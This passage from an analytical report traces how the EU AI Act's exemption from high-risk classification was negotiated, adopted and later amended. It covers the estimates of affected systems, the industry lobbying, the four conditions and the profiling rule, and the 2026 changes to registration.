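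The study put 19 systems (18%) in the high-risk class and 44 (42%) in the low-risk class. Another 42 (40%) were unclear, and one was possibly prohibited. If every unclear case turned out to be high-risk, the high-risk share would reach 58%. But appliedAI noted that in discussions with the European institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed likely to fall into the low-risk class.

Human resources accounted for nine of the 19 high-risk systems but only ten of the 106 systems overall. Without it, the high-risk share falls to about 10%. The overall share therefore depends heavily on the mix of systems in the library, which appliedAI did not present as representative of European companies. appliedAI also worked from short descriptions, which it said caused some of the doubt. Other doubts were about the law itself, such as what counts as allocating a "task" to a worker or when a bank acts "on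 behalf of" the police.

Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) used a larger sample in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*. They took 760 descriptions of AI projects from a German government-funded database and discarded those that were too vague, duplicated or otherwise unusable. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar independently classified the rest under the 2021 proposal, then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, all three agreed on 311 of the 514 projects in the final count.

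They classed 160 of the 514 projects as high-risk, or 31%. But 98 of these were medical devices, which become high-risk through product safety law, and only 25 projects, about 5% of the total, were high-risk because of Annex III. The 5% figure is the relevant one here because neither the Council's nor the Parliament's exemption applied to systems classed as high-risk through product safety law. It may be too low for AI in general, because companies and researchers chose whether to enter their projects and the database did not systematically cover government uses.

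The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026, tested the Commission's forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It examined 628 German AI start-ups and could classify 559 of them, of which 142, or 25.4%, had at least one high-risk use. This figure is above the forecast, but it is a share of companies, while the Commission was estimating a share of applications. It also includes systems covered by product safety law.

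None of these studies estimated how many systems an exemption would cover. Hauer and colleagues could not apply the accessory test because it came too late for their work, and appliedAI left the test out of its summary of the rules. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* and the 2026 study did not account for the final exemption.

One of appliedAI's cases shows why such an estimate would have been difficult. A bank's system flags suspicious transactions, and compliance officers investigate them. appliedAI classed it as high-risk under the policing entries. The bank's supplier could argue that the officers make the real decision, but the system determines which customers they look at, so its output is hardly negligible. Careful people could disagree about whether the system is exempt under the accessory test, and the Parliament's test would also require judging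 how much harm a false alarm does.

### Did lobbying produce the exemption?

The Czech companies, BusinessEurope and the US paper cannot have given the Council the idea of an exemption, because their comments came too late. In June 2022 the options paper had already recorded governments' doubts about Annex III and listed self-assessment by providers as an option. The accessory test was in a draft by July. The US paper responded to the September draft, the Czech companies wrote in November, and BusinessEurope's statement came 12 days after the ambassadors had agreed the text. It is still reasonable to suspect industry influence, since industry got an exemption and said it was pleased.

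Their specific requests also did poorly in the Council. The general approach left out the Czech companies' narrower definition of high-risk and the American appeals process, and it kept the implementing act that worried BusinessEurope. If the change from "if" to "unless" favoured anyone, it favoured the sceptics.

The Parliament's text came closer to what industry and the US government had requested. The Czech companies wanted a test of material risk, and the US wanted an individual assessment of likelihood and magnitude. The Parliament adopted a test of significant risk and let providers contest an authority's objection. The companies and the US made their requests months before the Parliament's vote, so they could have influenced it. But the Czech presidency had suggested general criteria for significant risk before any of these requests, and members of the Parliament could have taken the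 idea from there or worked it out themselves.

Companies had also been complaining about the law's breadth and cost since 2021. Some of the governments that voiced doubts in early 2022 may have been repeating what their national industries had told them in private. The options paper does not rule this out, because it does not name those governments or say where their concerns came from. The dated documents show that governments and companies wanted much the same thing, and that governments put the idea of an exemption into the Council's drafts before these companies publicly commented on its wording, but they do not show who had persuaded whom before June 2022.

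## What exemption was agreed in late 2023, and did it meet the objections?

Under the rule negotiators agreed on, a provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system performs one of four kinds of limited task and does not profile people. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but it does not need permission before selling the system. The rule answered some of the objections made in 2022 and 2023, mainly those about vagueness, but left the provider to decide first whether its own system is high-risk.

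### The September statement

By September 2023 both the Council and the Parliament had committed themselves to some form of exemption. That month 118 civil society organisations signed a joint statement against it, which Amnesty International published as *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*. They wanted the Commission's original Article 6 back, because under either new version a company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. They made four predictions:

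- Nobody would be certain which systems were high-risk.
- Member states would read the rule differently, which would fragment the EU's single market.
- National authorities would not have the resources to check providers' self-assessments properly.
- Unscrupulous developers would avoid the requirements and so gain an advantage over responsible ones.

The last point is partly about competition, and an honest software company could have made it too. A firm that pays to test and document its recruitment software has to compete on price with one that has simply declared similar software harmless. The statement was less fair to the Parliament's version, describing the provider's decision as unilateral and mentioning the duty to notify an authority only in a footnote.

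### The Spanish compromise of 25 September

The Spanish presidency's draft, in a Council of the European Union note, made listed systems high-risk by default and the exemption an exception. A provider could claim it if its system met at least one of three conditions:

1. The system performed a "narrow procedural task of low complexity", such as labelling or classifying files.
2. It confirmed or improved an accessory factor in a human assessment, without replacing that assessment.
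3. It did preparatory work for an assessment.

A recital gave a reason for each condition. Filing is so generic that using AI for it in a sensitive area adds little risk, a system that improves work a person has already done only adds a layer to that work, and the steps that follow preparatory work usually lower the risk. The third reason is the weakest, because drawing up a shortlist is preparatory to an interview, and the later steps do not help an applicant who was left off it.

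The draft dealt with most such cases through a separate rule that a listed system was always high-risk if it profiled people. Unlike the Council's 2022 recital on profiling, this rule was in the operative text and had no exceptions.

A provider claiming the exemption had to document its assessment before sale, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system. The database entry would name the condition the provider relied on and summarise why the provider considered the system exempt. Market surveillance authorities could make spot checks and order a provider to correct a wrong classification. They could fine a provider that failed to do so in time or that had misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

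This draft already omitted the Parliament's advance notification, the three-month period for objections, and the authorities' yearly reports on the notifications they received. It also omitted the Council's plan for the Commission to define the exemption in binding implementing acts. It instead provided for guidelines and gave the Commission the power to update the conditions.

The presidency reported one remaining difference with the Parliament, which wanted to change the three conditions to give providers "more flexibility". Although the Parliament had proposed the stricter procedure in June, its test then was only whether a system posed a significant risk, which left providers far more room for argument than a short list of permitted tasks. The Parliament seems to have wanted some of that room back after losing the notification procedure that had served as a check on it.

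### From the failed trilogue to the deal

On 29 September the member states' ambassadors gave the presidency a revised mandate and some flexibility. The talks on 2 and 3 October still "proved inconclusive" on both the classification mechanism and the list, according to a later Council of the European Union note.

Ten days later the Parliament's lawyers became involved. Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns* reports that the Parliament's legal office had criticised the exemptions in a legal opinion. Schmalenberger (2023) requested a copy in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*, a public application for access to documents. The Parliament replied that its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, only a "non-paper", or informal document, of 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III. The criticism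 therefore carried less institutional weight than the press reports suggested.

The Parliament's lead negotiators kept the exemption anyway. According to Digital Watch, their revised text had four conditions, including one for systems that identify patterns in decisions. It also kept the profiling rule, the authorities' power to fine providers for misclassification, and the Commission's power to adjust the conditions.

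DOT Europe (2023), an association of large internet companies, objected to the profiling rule in a letter to the negotiators on 23 October, the day before the fourth trilogue. It argued that treating all profiling as high-risk would go against fitting the rules to the risk of each use, would be inconsistent with EU data protection law, and could add an overly broad new area to Annex III. It wanted profiling to count as high-risk only where it had "significant legal effects on the individual".

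The claim about a new area was wrong on the September wording, which applied the rule only to systems already on the list. A shop that profiled its customers to recommend shoes would not have been covered. The complaint about proportion was stronger, because some profiling within a listed use is trivial. But under DOT Europe's alternative, each provider would have had to judge how seriously its product affected people, the kind of judgement critics of the exemption least trusted providers to make. The negotiators kept the rule without a threshold.

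Negotiators agreed on the wording of Article 6 at the fourth trilogue, which began on 24 October. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), a note the law firm wrote two days later, describes the exemption's four conditions as if a system had to meet all of them, but both the September draft and the adopted Act require only one. The firm also asked who would have to prove that a system qualified, and reported that the Commission's power to change the conditions was still unsettled. The last trilogue opened on 6 December and ended in a political deal on the whole Act, including the exemption.

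### The adopted rule

Article 6(3) of the Act combines the Parliament's and the Council's tests. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The significant-risk test was the Parliament's idea, and the quoted wording derives from the Council's test. The exemption applies if a system meets any of four conditions listed in the article.

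| September 2023 draft | Adopted condition | Example from the Act's recitals |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task of low complexity | Narrow procedural task | Turning unstructured data into structured data |
| Confirms or improves an accessory factor of a human assessment | Improves the result of a completed human activity | Polishing the language of a document someone has drafted |
| None | Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern |
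| Preparatory task for a listed assessment | Preparatory task for a listed assessment | Indexing files or translating documents |

The Parliament got some of the flexibility it had asked for. The first condition no longer included the words "of low complexity", so a technically sophisticated system can qualify if its task is narrow. The condition on patterns was new. The second condition became stricter in one respect, because the person must now have finished the work before the system improves it.

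Under the last part of Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, a definition the Act takes from data protection law.

The procedure is close to the one in the Spanish draft. Under Article 6(4), the provider documents its assessment before sale and hands it over if a national authority asks. Article 49(2) requires the provider to register itself and the system in the EU database, most of which is open to the public. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain authorities can read.

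Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline. It also informs the Commission and the other member states if the system is in use outside the authority's country. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

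This partly answers Morgan Lewis's question about proof. The provider must document its reasons, but the authority must find grounds for suspicion and then establish that the provider was wrong.

The Commission can add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems that do not meet the existing conditions pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that deletion is necessary to protect people. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

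### One recruitment tool under four texts

Suppose a company sells recruitment software in two versions. The basic version copies the contents of CVs into a table with columns for name, qualifications and previous jobs. The advanced version scores the applicants and ranks them by suitability. Recruitment was on the list of high-risk uses in every text of the Act.

| Text | Converts CVs into a table | Ranks applicants |
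|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | High-risk on a literal reading | High-risk |
| Council, 2022 | Probably exempt as purely accessory; the provider tells nobody | Almost certainly high-risk, since profiling does not typically count as accessory |
| Parliament, 2023 | Probably exempt; the provider notifies an authority and can sell at once | Probably high-risk, though the provider could argue that the risk is not significant |
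| Adopted Act | Exempt as a narrow procedural task; the provider documents and registers it | High-risk, because ranking people by suitability is profiling |

The adopted Act is the clearest source on both versions. Its recitals give the conversion of unstructured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Under the profiling rule, the ranking cannot be exempted as harmless on the ground that a recruiter makes the final choice. Estonia had warned against that argument in 2022.

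Products between the two versions are harder to classify. If the basic version starts to estimate each applicant's seniority from their job titles, it is evaluating people, which is probably profiling. A program that sets aside incomplete application forms does not evaluate anyone, so the profiling rule does not apply. The provider could rely on the first condition, because checking for empty boxes is a narrow task. But if no recruiter ever opens the rejected forms, the program has eliminated those applicants, and an authority could argue that it materially influences the outcome and so fails the general test. Article 6(3) reads as though meeting one condition is enough, which favours the provider.

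The Act also doesn't fully solve the problem of customers using a product in ways its maker didn't expect. The four conditions depend on what a system is intended to do. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the definition of intended purpose, which covers the provider's promotional and sales materials as well as its instructions and technical documentation. A company therefore cannot safely call its product a filing tool in the contract and advertise it as a way to find the best candidates. This meets a good part of Estonia's objection about contract terms, but it does not help when the provider describes a CV converter honestly and an employer then deletes the rows for all candidates without a university degree.

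### Uncertainty and the late guidelines

The four conditions and the profiling rule partly met the signatories' first objection, because they are more definite than either "purely accessory" or "significant risk". Much still depends on words such as "narrow" and "preparatory". The Act left their practical meaning to Commission guidelines, which had to include examples of both high-risk and other systems.

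The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and asked for comments. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the draft the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to apply the rules. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's guide, explains that the guidelines are not law but that authorities will start from them, so a provider that departs from them needs to document its reasons. The consultation ended on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

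Companies and civil society both found the draft unclear. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups complained of legal uncertainty and of too many systems, including general-purpose AI, falling into the high-risk class. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, warned that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent application. This warning is close to the 2023 prediction that national interpretations would differ.

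Interest groups would probably have found fault with any draft, so their complaints are weak evidence that the rule is unclear. The Commission's delay is better evidence, because more than two years after the political deal it had still not settled on examples of what the exemption covers. It is not yet known whether national authorities will disagree, because none has had to apply the rule. Article 80 makes them share their findings on systems used across borders, which should help, but only after a product is on sale.

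### Supervision and the fight over registration

The exemption did less to meet the objections about weak supervision. Under the Parliament's version, each claim would have gone to an authority for review. Under the Act, the provider enters the claim in a database, and no authority has to read it. Authorities may make checks, but they are required to act only if they have sufficient reason for suspicion.

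The penalties are also weaker than the Parliament's proposed fine for selling a misclassified system too early, which would have applied whatever the provider's motives. Article 80 provides no fine for a provider that made a careless mistake and corrects it on time. An authority can fine a provider for the misclassification itself only if it establishes that the provider was trying to avoid the requirements. The written assessment may help to prove this, although such a provider is unlikely to write down its real reasons.

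Registration is the main safeguard that survived. One way it improves on the Parliament's notification is that journalists, trade unions and competitors can search the public database, while a notification would have gone to officials. A competitor that has paid for full compliance has a strong motive to report a rival's doubtful claim to the exemption. Job applicants gain less because the entry describes the product but does not name the employers that use it.

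On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting this safeguard, Article 49(2), as part of the "AI omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, but authorities could not easily have requested the assessment of a system they did not know existed. In EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), 60 organisations, independent public authorities and individuals called on the legislators to reject the deletion. They argued that it would weaken enforcement and legal certainty while saving companies very little. They were probably right about the savings, because providers must write the assessment anyway and the registration entry is only a short form.

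The Parliament and the Council agreed on the package on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament voted for it on 16 June, according to Osborne Clarke's regulatory update *Artificial intelligence*. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the duty to register, which its recitals call "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But under the law, the registration form no longer includes the summary of the provider's grounds or the list of member states where the system is available.

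The first deletion matters more because competitors and journalists can no longer see why a provider thinks its system meets one of the four conditions. The entry still shows which condition the provider relies on, but only an authority can ask for the full assessment. The second deletion makes it harder for an authority to identify the exempted systems on sale in its own country.

The same regulation gives some support to the prediction that authorities would be overstretched, because it lists the late creation of national supervisory structures as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Authorities set up late are not necessarily short of staff, but they have less time to prepare for checking exempted systems. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, about 16 months later than first planned. No provider has to rely on the exemption until then, so the prediction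 that unscrupulous developers will abuse it remains untested.
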